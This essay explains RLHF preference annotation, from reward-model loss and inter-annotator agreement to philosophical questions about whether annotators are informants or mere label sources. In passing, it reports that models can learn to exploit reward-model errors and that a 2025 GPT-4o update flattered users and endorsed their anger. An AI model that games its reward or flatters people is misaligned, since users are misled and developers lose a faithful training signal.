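# Human annotators in preference data collection: informants or sources of labels?

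## What do annotators do when a model is trained on preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This makes it fluent, but it will also reproduce the abusive and false text it learned from. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one, so developers pay people to compare the model's answers and mark the better one. These people are called annotators (also "labellers", "raters" or "crowdworkers"). A developer can treat annotators as informants and use their knowledge, or treat them only as sources of labels. Which it does depends a good deal on what happens to their judgements afterwards.

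The fullest public account of that path is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have disclosed much less since. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found most of the information in reports from 2022 and 2023.

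### From the screen to the stored label

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A is a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure tablets, with advice to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is a warm assurance that an occasional dose is nothing to worry about. An annotator sees the prompt, the two answers and a page of instructions on what counts as better. She used to be a nurse and knows of patients who were harmed by taking the two together, and she clicks A.

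The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and this record is the label "A over B".

Real projects vary this routine. Ouyang and colleagues showed an annotator between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking, which gave them between six and 36 pairs to compare. They left out of the training data any pairs that the annotator had ranked equal. They told annotators to work out what the writer of the prompt wanted, which involved some guessing because the annotators were not the users, and to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of models that score answers, annotators may consult a search engine or another AI model before they decide, and the developers discard any pair that an annotator cannot decide.

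### From the label to the model

The labels train a second model, the reward model. It is a language model with a changed last layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number instead of more text. Call the numbers for the two ibuprofen answers r_A and r_B. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, for paired comparisons of any kind, turns them into a prediction of the annotator's choice:

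P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a simple model in which each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = exp(r) lets the score r take any value and yields the formula above. In this model, people's choices are a noisy reflection of the hidden strengths. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

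Training fits the scores to the labels. For each label there is a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator in fact made:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

If r_A exceeds r_B by 1, the reward model assigns a probability of 0.73 to A and 0.27 to B. The nurse chose A, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she had chosen B, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or 1.31.

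| Score gap, r_A − r_B | Predicted chance of A | Loss if she chose A | Loss if she chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

After each label, training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other choice, which was 0.27 in the nurse's case and would have been 0.73 if she had picked B. An unexpected choice therefore moves the scores further than an expected one, whatever the annotator's reason. If a hundred annotators judged this one pair and 73 chose A, a score gap of about 1 would give the lowest total loss. The gap is therefore an estimate of how often annotators would choose one answer over the other, expressed as log odds.

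*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the step from choices to scores through economics, psychology and control theory. It lists the idea that all preferences can be quantified and measured among the assumptions inherited from this history. It also points out that social scientists have rarely settled that debate in theory, and that each subfield continued its work by agreeing on its own methods.

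Annotators take no part in the last stage. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this stage. They also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model's wording drifts from that of the version it started from. Without a constraint like this, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. By this stage, the nurse's click has slightly adjusted a reward model that scores answers about tax and knitting as well as ibuprofen.

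Direct preference optimization, an increasingly popular alternative, uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces the scores in the loss above with the language model's own probabilities for the two answers, measured against the starting model's. Training on this loss directly makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Each comparison carries little information, but training on comparisons works. Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT was also trained on answers that annotators wrote in full, so the improvement did not come from the comparisons alone. But a second group of annotators, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, and critics of what a label leaves out need to account for that result.

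### Four decisions

Before training a model on preferences, a project has to decide which annotators to select, what instructions to give them, and how to check and aggregate their answers. Coyne (2026) lists these decisions in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* and argues that the right choices depend on whether annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority.

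For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first had to pass a screening test. According to Chalkidis, it mainly measured how closely candidates agreed with the developers in flagging sensitive content and ranking answers.

The meaning of an annotator's choice depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could make opposite choices on the same prompt. When Anthropic collected data on harm in 2022, it asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful reply, so choosing a reply counted against it.

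Developers have two common ways to check the results. One is to use gold labels, which are answers the designers fix in advance. They mix items with gold labels into the work, or set them as an entrance test, and count how often the annotator gives the expected answer. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, chose its annotators from 70 applicants by their consistency with gold-standard evaluations, the clarity of their justifications and their awareness of the domain. A gold test catches people who click at random, but on its own it cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one who knows better than the designers. If the designers had marked the cheerful ibuprofen answer as correct, the nurse's correct choice would be counted as an error.

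The other check is inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. Raw percentages can mislead here, because two people who click at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose A on 45 of them and both choose B on 30, so they agree on 75. The first chose A 55 times and the second 60 times. If each had clicked at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on A in 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the pairs and on B in 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, for a chance agreement of 0.51. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49, about halfway between chance, at 0, and perfect agreement, at 1. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. Two annotators who each flag a random 5% of outputs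 as harmful will agree on about 90% of them, but their kappa will be zero.

The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this high for such a complex task, and noted that researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed 73% of the time. On a two-way choice with evenly split answers, 72.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. Competent people therefore differ on many pairs, and agreement alone doesn't show that annotators are right, since they can share a mistake.

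Finally, the developer decides how to combine multiple judgments of the same pair. If two of three annotators choose A, the developer may record a plain "A" or a two-thirds share for A.

### Who the annotators are in 2025 and 2026

*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, divides paid annotators into generalists, who do small tasks of any kind, and subject experts, such as doctors who label medical data or lawyers who label legal answers. Some find work on open marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others through firms that do only data labelling, such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Much of the general work has gone to countries with cheaper labour, including Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela.

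Developers confirm only the outline of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has one short paragraph on crowd workers. The company engages them through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave). The paragraph covers fair pay and safe working practices but gives no numbers, countries or qualifications. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of developers' openness, reproduces a somewhat longer list of data sources that Anthropic published for the earlier Claude 4 models. Besides public web pages and third-party data, the training data came from data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who had opted in and Anthropic's own staff or systems. That list covers all the training data, not just preference labels.

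*PLLuM* is unusual in reporting what share of its annotators came from within the project. About 40% were researchers and trained specialists from the project. The rest were outside contributors with varied academic and professional backgrounds, hired through a contractor after a competitive tender.

Users may also supply labels when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a ChatGPT answer. They are not screened, instructed or paid, and they rate one answer rather than compare two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added one based on these ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together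 weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably made the shift in behaviour worse. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, but not whether she liked it for being accurate or for being flattering.

Some projects ask paid annotators for more than which answer they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had them rate each answer from 1 to 7 and mark, yes or no, whether it contained invented facts, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. The researchers used these marks to evaluate finished models, but Chalkidis found no mention of their being used to train the reward model. Anthropic's 2022 project recorded how strongly annotators preferred an answer, discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Meta went further with Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss, which requires a wider gap between the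 answers' scores when the annotator marked one as much better. The margin reflects how much better the annotator thought the answer was, but not her reasons for preferring it.

Suppose a second annotator sees the ibuprofen pair, knows nothing about the drug, and clicks A because it is longer. His label is identical to the nurse's, so at the same score gap it produces the same loss of 0.31 and pushes the reward model equally far in the same direction. The nurse's reasons might still reach the developers in another way. OpenAI, for example, answered the InstructGPT annotators' questions in a shared chat room and revised its guidelines as the project went on. But the training loss takes only the label from the annotator, not the reasons behind it. This raises the question of whether it leaves out anything that the developers needed to know or owed it to the nurse to hear.

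## What is the difference between an informant and a source of information?

The philosopher Edward Craig drew the distinction in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). An informant is a person who tells an inquirer something. A source of information is anything from which an inquirer can work something out, such as a barometer, a tree stump or a man with wet shoes. The same person can play either role, depending on how the inquirer treats her. Craig argued that the concept of knowledge is tied to informants and not to mere sources.

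### Why people need informants

Philosophers have usually tried to define knowledge by listing conditions and testing the list against counterexamples. Craig instead asked what people gain from having the concept. He observed that every known language seems to have a comfortable equivalent of "know", which suggests that the word meets some very general need (quoted in Cassidy-Brinn, 2011, *Epistemic Authority in Context*).

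To find the need that the concept of knowledge meets, Craig imagined a simplified community, which he called the epistemic state of nature. *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) describes its members as talking face to face, cooperating, depending on one another for information and differing in skill. Someone at the top of a tree can see whether a tiger is approaching the village, but someone on the ground can't, and has to find the lookout and tell her apart from people who would guess or lie. Craig's hypothesis is that "knowing" is, at its core, a tag for people like the lookout. The same situation arises wherever one person needs what another has found out, so he wasn't describing a specific event in prehistory.

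Kusch and McKenna list six marks of someone who deserves the tag on a given question:

- She is as likely to be right as the inquirer's present needs require.
- She is honest.
- She can get the inquirer to believe her.
- The inquirer can reach her here and now.
- The inquirer can understand her.
- The inquirer can detect that she is a good informant on this question.

Craig meant these marks to describe the typical case and expected people to still use the concept when one or two were missing. The last mark depends on what he called indicator properties, which are features that an inquirer can observe and that reliably accompany being right. For example, someone up a tree is more likely to be right about whether a tiger is nearby. Medical questions usually require several indicator properties together. A nursing qualification or a pass in a screening test could be an indicator property for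 an annotator, provided that people who have it tend to be right about the question. A test that measures agreement with the developers selects people who think like them, and those people are good informants only where the developers are already right.

The tag for good informants is at first relative to whoever is asking. Kelp (2013), in *A Practical Explication of the Knowledge Rule of Informative Speech Acts*, repeats Craig's example of Luigi, who has seen where the body is buried but won't tell. Luigi obviously knows, yet he is no use as an informant. According to Craig, once people began to recommend informants to one another, they cared less about whether a particular inquirer could reach or recognise the informant. They also raised the standard of reliability, because they could not foresee how much a stranger would stake on the answer. These changes led to the ordinary concept of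 knowledge, which applies to Luigi.

The people who recommend an informant may be worse judges of informants than the inquirer is, which matters to a developer who hires through a data company. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, credits this worry to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy and answers that to recommend someone is to certify that she meets a high standard. That is a fair account of what a recommendation ought to be, but it doesn't help an inquirer spot a careless one.

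Critics have also asked whether Craig found the right function for the concept of knowledge. Some think people say "she knows" mainly to signal that an inquiry can stop. Others point out that people also talk about knowledge when nobody needs an informant. For example, someone who says that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the sun is not recommending him as an informant. Kusch and McKenna concede the Galileo case and allow that the concept may have several functions, but they think Craig worked out his proposal in far more detail than his rivals did theirs.

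The distinction between informants and sources of information does not depend on the outcome. In *Group Testimony?*, Miranda Fricker sets out to show the distinction's appeal without relying on the more contentious parts of Craig's story.

### Telling someone something

Fricker imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, from which she can infer that the afternoon was sunny. In a second version, she is upstairs and hears him mutter to himself that he forgot the sun cream. In a third, she hears him say so to a companion. She learns about the weather in all three cases, but he is only a source of information for her. In the third, he is also an informant for the companion. Someone who speaks is therefore an informant only for the people he addresses.

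If the police use the mud on Luigi's boots to find the buried body, they have used him as a source of information. If he instead relents and tells them where it is, he is their informant, although they learn the same fact.

According to Fricker, telling adds a response to somebody's need to know. The informant has to ask herself whether the thing is true and answer for the inquirer's benefit, so she briefly takes on his purpose as her own. Craig wrote that in such situations people treat each other as "subjects with a common purpose". MacBain draws attention to Craig's further remark that an informant can understand why the inquirer wants the information as well as what he asked.

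An informant can work out why someone is asking a question and give a more useful answer. If a man asks a nurse whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets, she may realise that he wants to get rid of a headache, ask which tablets he takes and suggest another painkiller. A chart of drug interactions can't do that, and neither can the nurse if he only lets her answer yes or no.

The two also differ in what the inquirer may complain about afterwards. Fricker borrows an example from the philosopher Annette Baier. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he slept in one morning, they could be disappointed but would have no grievance, because they had relied on him without trusting him. Fricker adds a neighbour who asks Kant the time. If he reads it off a watch he knows is unreliable and doesn't warn her, she can resent it.

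Baier thought that trust differs from reliance in depending on the other person's goodwill. Fricker accepts Richard Holton's counterexample that separated parents with very little goodwill left can still trust each other to look after the children. She amends the account so that trusting someone means relying on her to do something competently and for the right sorts of reason. This allows informants to be paid. A patient pays a doctor for an opinion and still trusts her to give it because she believes it. On this account, a developer could trust an annotator in the same way.

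Telling can also fail because of the hearer. It needs uptake, which in Fricker's account means that the hearer recognises the speaker's intention to tell him something. This recognition is only a minimum, since he can recognise that she is telling him something and still ignore it. Uptake in a fuller sense means treating what she says as a reason to believe it because she is in a position to know.

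### Treating a knower merely as a source

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Fricker applied the distinction to ethics. She described a wrong she called testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. One of her examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood has good grounds to suspect Ripley over her fiancé's disappearance, but the fiancé's father dismisses them as female intuition. Fricker argues that he wrongs Marge as a knower. She called the central harm epistemic objectification, in which the hearer demotes a person who could inform him to a mere source of information, like a felled tree whose rings reveal its age.

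The objection is to treating someone merely as a source of information, and using a person as a source is often harmless. A host who infers from a guest's dripping umbrella that it is raining does the guest no wrong. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose analysis of objectification Fricker relies on, gives the example of using a partner's stomach as a pillow, which is harmless between people who usually treat each other as much more than objects. Doctors read a patient's pallor as evidence and then listen to what she says. Psychologists who time people's reactions treat them purely as sources for an hour, but a volunteer who understood the arrangement and wasn't trying to tell the psychologist anything has no obvious complaint. So a developer does nothing objectionable simply by counting clicks. Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice also requires prejudice, and a procedure that discards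 every annotator's reasons alike does not meet it on that basis alone. Whether the whole arrangement wrongs annotators in some other way is a separate question.

In *Epistemic Objectification as the Primary Harm of Testimonial Injustice*, Aidan McGlynn (2019) agrees with Fricker that testimonial injustice objectifies people, but thinks she tied objectification too closely to inertness, or treating someone as if she had no agency. Several cases in the literature don't fit her account. Interrogators at Guantánamo Bay dismissed a detainee's true statements as lies, and only an agent can lie. An inquirer may treat a woman as an informant and still ignore that she has questions of her own. People may also take an Asian American student to be an authority on mathematics because of a stereotype, which credits her with plenty of agency.

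Some philosophers have concluded that "othering", in which the hearer only partly recognises a person's agency, better describes the harm. McGlynn keeps the idea of objectification but widens it. Nussbaum listed seven ways of treating a person as a thing, including inertness, instrumentality (using her as a tool) and fungibility (treating her as interchangeable with others of her kind). The mathematics student is treated as fungible, because any other Asian American student would have served the same purpose.

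The wider account fits annotation better than Fricker's original does. Annotators read, compare and judge, so it would be odd to say that a developer treats them as inert. But a project that gives each comparison to whichever qualified worker is free treats those workers as interchangeable, however much thought the comparison takes. Annotators may also be unable to ask anything of the people who wrote the questions they answer.

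Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice is for hearers to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that she is telling the truth. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* that a hearer can do this and still wrong the speaker. She describes male scientists who judge their female colleagues' reliability correctly but overrate their own, and so never accept anything the women report.

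Lackey also disputes Fricker's claim that too much credibility doesn't in itself wrong a speaker as a knower. If people turn to a black man as the expert on drugs simply because he is black, crediting him with this knowledge insults him, whether or not it later disadvantages him. This seems right, and it means that asking people for their knowledge doesn't guarantee treating them well as knowers. A developer who recruits an annotator to judge answers about the annotator's own community could make the same mistake by assuming that membership makes her an expert on whatever people associate with that community.

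Annotation may also have a counterpart to Lackey's overconfident scientists. Designers could rate an annotator as highly reliable and still treat their own gold label as beyond correction. The comparison is imperfect because designers may have excellent evidence for a gold label, while Lackey's scientists have no evidence for their self-confidence.

Lackey also doesn't think that people must always be assessing one another. A surgeon need not consider during an operation how reliable the nurses are about the weather. But she also imagines scientists who form no view of their female colleagues' reliability because they never intend to rely on them, and who therefore miss data that would have changed their results. The important difference between these cases is whether the unexamined knowledge is relevant to the work. A former nurse's knowledge of drug interactions is clearly relevant to comparing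 two answers about ibuprofen.

### What a click could mean

There is a good case that an annotator who clicks "A is better" is telling the developer something. Unlike the man muttering about sun cream, she is answering a question she was asked. People often tell each other things without speaking, as when a juror raises a hand or a traveller ticks a box on a customs form. *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015) describes telling as an act in which a speaker offers her word to an intended audience through a shared language. Two buttons with agreed meanings could count as a very small shared language.

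The doubt is about uptake, the hearer's recognition that the speaker intends to tell them something. A click goes into a file and then into a loss function, often without anyone at the developer looking at it, so no person recognises the annotator's intention to tell them that A is better. One could reply that the developer recognised this intention in advance by setting up the question, much as an election authority recognises votes that a machine will count. As Fricker reports, Lackey counts as testimony any act by which a speaker reasonably intends to convey information, or which a hearer reasonably takes to convey it. A click easily meets that definition, even if it doesn't count as telling in Fricker's narrower sense.

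Even if an annotator can tell someone something by clicking, it is still unclear what. When the nurse from the earlier example prefers the cautious answer about ibuprofen, her click could be read in at least four ways.

| Reading | What her click would mean | When she would be wrong | If a colleague clicks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a liking | "I like A more" | She doesn't like it more | Both can be right |
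| Asserting that A is better | "A is the better answer" | A is not the better answer | They contradict each other |
| Applying a rule | "A wins under your guidelines" | The guidelines don't favour A | One has misapplied the rule, or the rule is unclear |
| Guessing what the requester wants | "You would choose A" | The requester would not choose A | They have made opposite guesses about the same person |

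If an annotator is reporting that she likes response A, she is an informant about herself, and she is about as well placed as anyone could be to know. If the developer wants to know something else, such as whether A is safe advice, he has to infer it from the fact that she likes it, and on that question she is a source of information.

Her nursing experience counts most directly if she is asserting that A is better. This reading also sets the strictest standard for her. Kelp defends the rule that a person should tell others only what she knows, and he excludes predictions because they express less than outright belief. Someone who predicts rain expresses only more confidence in rain than in a dry day. Many clicks must express no more than this. An annotator who has to choose and leans only slightly towards A presses the same button as one who is certain, but she isn't telling anyone, in Kelp's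 sense, that A is better.

Comparing answers raises a further difficulty. Some philosophers hold that a person can know something when the alternative is q but not when the alternatives include r. An annotator might see that answer A is correct when the other answer, B, is absurd, but be unable to tell A from a third answer with a subtle error. Craig, discussing the general case, concluded that someone in this position lacks genuine knowledge and is only a potential source of information. His conclusion applies to the claim that A is correct, but the annotator may still know that A is better than B, which is all the developer asked.

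An annotator who applies a rule may not believe that the answer she chooses is better. If the guidelines told the nurse to prefer the friendlier answer, she could correctly choose B even if she thought it was dangerous. The developer would learn from her click how the guidelines apply, but not what she knows about ibuprofen.

Guessing what the requester wants is a natural strategy for an annotator whose pay depends on his approval. She is then trying to describe his opinion, which he knows better than she does. If he treats her click as an independent judgement, he is partly getting his own view back. The case is different when an annotator tries to work out what the writer of a prompt wanted, because she may understand the writer better than the developer does.

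All four readings produce the same label, "A over B", and an annotator can switch between them in one afternoon. A developer can narrow the possibilities by wording the question more specifically. "Which is better?" could mean "Which do you like more?" or "Which would be safer for someone on blood pressure tablets?" The right question depends on what the judgement is for, the issue Coyne's account of annotation addresses.

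### How to tell whether an annotator is an informant

Craig was not writing about annotation, but his distinction and the later work on it suggest some practical tests of whether an annotator is an informant. One is whether the developers chose her for what she knows. Craig's inquirer looks for signs that a person is likely to be right about the question, and a developer who considers only price and availability does not. The sign need not be expertise, since an ordinary user is well placed to say what ordinary users like.

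The developers should also want to know whether an annotator can say more than the question asks for. An informant who understands what an inquirer wants to know can tell him something he didn't know to ask about. An annotator can do this only if she has somewhere to write it, such as a comment box, and someone reads what she writes.

Being able to challenge the question gives an annotator a larger role. The nurse may think that both answers are unsafe, or that the choice depends on which tablets the user takes. The developers treat her as a participant in the inquiry if she can say so and have them reconsider the item, but not if she can only choose an answer or skip.

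Developers can also credit an annotator, both by believing her as far as her record and experience justify and by acknowledging that a correction or a new guideline came from her. Public acknowledgement is the weaker sign that they treat her as an informant, since an anonymous tip can inform the police just as well as a signed one.

These tests come in degrees, and someone can fail several and still be an informant. A witness who must answer yes or no under cross-examination can't add anything or object to the question, but she is still telling the court something. She is an informant because the court may believe her on the grounds that she was there.

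For this reason, the most revealing test is whether an annotator's answer can change the designers' minds because they think she knows something. A barometer can change someone's mind about the weather, but not because they think it knows anything. If the nurse contradicts a mistaken gold label, designers who treat her as an instrument will record her answer as an error and perhaps remove her from the project, while those who treat her as an informant will ask for her reasons before deciding who made the mistake.

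## What are annotators' judgements meant to contribute to training?

Whether designers are wrong to overrule the nurse without asking for her reasons depends on what they hired her to contribute. Coyne observes that developers rarely make this explicit, and distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgements can play: extension, evidence and authority.

### The three roles

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to new cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. An annotator tries to give the answer the designers would have given. If the designers look at the case and disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her answer.

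In the evidence role, annotators give the designers reasons to believe something, and it would be irrational for the designers to ignore those reasons just because they disagreed. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of a drug is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people find a word rude. An annotator can provide evidence about a fact only if she has some way of knowing it. She can provide evidence about a community's views if she is a good judge of them or if she is part of a representative sample of its members.

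In the authority role, annotators give the designers reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action, with theoretical authorities, who give reasons for belief. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority. On Coyne's account, annotators with practical authority matter because of who they are, not because their judgements match some standard. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

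Coyne thinks that a group of annotators can have this authority, but only if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to be bound by them. Taking an annotation job is not enough by itself. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and borrows arguments from philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot instead of electing them.

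One objection is that annotators nearly always answer questions about some quality, such as harmfulness, so they seem to be offering evidence. Coyne replies that many questions are so open, and many cases so hard, that an answer is more like a decision. For example, someone who answers "Which do you prefer?" need not be giving evidence of anything.

### One question in each role

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a best man's speech, and the reply includes a joke about the groom's stammer. The developer asks 100 annotators whether the reply is offensive. Thirty-five say yes and 65 say no.

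If the annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, they are really being asked, "Would the designers call this offensive?" If the designers' policy forbids jokes about disabilities, then 65 people have misapplied it, and the designers can reverse all 65 answers without losing any information they wanted. They could also have saved money by asking three people who knew the policy well.

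Now suppose the designers want evidence about a fact, such as whether the joke demeans people who stammer. A majority could be wrong about that. If most of the 35 stammer themselves, they may know from experience how such jokes affect people who stammer, and the designers may have good reason to believe them over the other 65. If the policy allowed the joke, the designers would also have reason to reconsider the policy.

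If the designers want evidence about what the community thinks, the result is that 35% of the group find the joke offensive, and nobody has made a mistake. If the annotators are a random sample, the figure for the whole population is probably within about nine percentage points of 35%. The designers still have to decide what to do, since they may not want to offend a third of their users.

If the group has authority, its vote is binding. Under majority rule, the developer has to allow the joke even if every designer dislikes it. If the developer had instead agreed beforehand that a third of the votes was enough to forbid a reply, the 35 would win. The developer is free to act against a poll, even one that involves the same people and produces the same count as a vote.

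Coyne himself thinks that offensiveness is usually a question about community standards.

### What each role requires of a project

Each role calls for different choices in the four decisions that a project makes before training.

| Role | Selection | Instructions | Checking | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would; remove those who diverge | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels; agreement between annotators | One verdict per item, with disagreement treated as noise |
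| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of people giving each answer |
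| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to say this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A fair voting rule, which needs a moral argument |

Gold labels suit extension because the designers' answer is correct by definition. Agreement between annotators is a good sign when they are all trying to match the designers' opinion or identify a fact. A poll has no such shared target, so a pollster who removed respondents for disagreeing with the majority would ruin it. Similarly, a legislature that expelled its minority would lose its claim to be representative.

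The roles also explain why people who call for more varied annotators can want different things. Coyne distinguishes diversity, which is a wide range of relevant differences, from representation, which means matching the make-up of the population. Diversity helps an inquiry into what harms people, because the people affected by a harm may be the only ones who foresee it. A poll or a vote needs representation. Designers who only want annotators to extend their own judgement need neither, and would do best with annotators who resemble them.

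A single verdict per item is easiest to defend for factual questions, where Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 will be right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original assumptions, although weaker versions exist. Annotators who share a misconception about ibuprofen, or a liking for long answers, will make the same errors, and adding more of them won't help much.

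Experimental evidence suggests that the wording of the question changes the labels. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to judge clothes, meals, dogs and online comments, with 2,000 items of each kind. For each item, 20 people said whether it had each of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Another 20 read a rule that forbade those features and said whether the item broke it. If a person in the first group marked any of the features, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that person.

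People found fewer violations when the researchers asked about the rule. The two groups differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. When the researchers tested items one by one, the difference was significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, which are the closest of the four to chatbot replies. Telling the first group what kind of setting the judgement was for did not remove the effect. AI models trained on the factual answers found violations more often than people did.

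The factual question resembles a request for evidence, while answering the question about the rule means applying someone else's judgement. A developer therefore can't safely use answers to one as answers to the other. The study doesn't test the authority role, because none of the participants had any say over the rules.

### Which roles can one judgement combine?

Coyne argues that authority and extension are inconsistent, because annotators have authority only if their decisions are independent of the designers' wishes. A developer removes that independence by selecting annotators who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they stray.

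This holds for any single judgement, but a project can use both roles in turn. A representative panel could decide what the policy on jokes should be, and hired annotators could then apply that policy to thousands of replies. A judge combines similar roles in one job, applying a statute where it is clear and using her own discretion where it isn't. Coyne says that annotators' discretion can be limited, and that a verdict about harmfulness must at least be a reasonable view of harmfulness. A developer can therefore limit a group's options without dictating its decision.

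Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the designers' opinion and the facts are different targets. They are compatible when the designers want the chatbot to follow the facts rather than their own opinion. If they want its medical advice to be correct, whatever they themselves believe about medicine, an annotator serves their wishes by getting the medicine right, and they should choose her for her medical knowledge instead of her resemblance to them. Similarly, designers who want to follow the community's sense of what is offensive should choose people who represent or understand the community. In either case, this only works if the designers let an annotator's answer stand when it surprises them, or at least look into it.

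Authority and evidence are the easiest to combine. A person can have reason to accept a verdict both because it is probably correct and because the people who gave it had the right to decide. Coyne uses an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people should comply with a jury's verdict because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) proposes two similar conditions for combining many people's wills in an AI system. People must participate actively and continuously, an idea from Rousseau, and the process must be good at finding the right answer, an idea from Estlund. A single paid annotation session hardly meets the first condition.

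The combination can still create a conflict for an annotator. If she thinks the stammer joke is harmless but knows that most of the people she represents would object to it, she can't both report her own belief and speak for them, so someone has to tell her which to do.

### How should a developer choose?

Coyne's main criterion is what would make an answer right. If the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, designers should normally look for evidence about the fact, unless they are experts themselves. If it depends on what a community believes or values, such as whether a tone is culturally appropriate, they should look for evidence about the community. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, Coyne thinks designers should choose between extension and authority instead of looking for evidence.

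Companies have an interest in how their own products talk, which Coyne treats as a kind of property right that favours extension in matters of style. Extension also keeps the developer responsible for harm, since it could otherwise say that it had good reason not to interfere with its annotators. But extension lets a few designers make decisions that affect many people, which favours authority for high-impact decisions.

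He applies these criteria to some examples. Designers should decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, perhaps using evidence of what customers like. Community standards determine whether it may repeat offensive words from popular songs. The correct dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, and he says designers know no more about it than annotators do. Annotators may still not know enough, so a developer who follows his criteria will need to hire people such as pharmacists.

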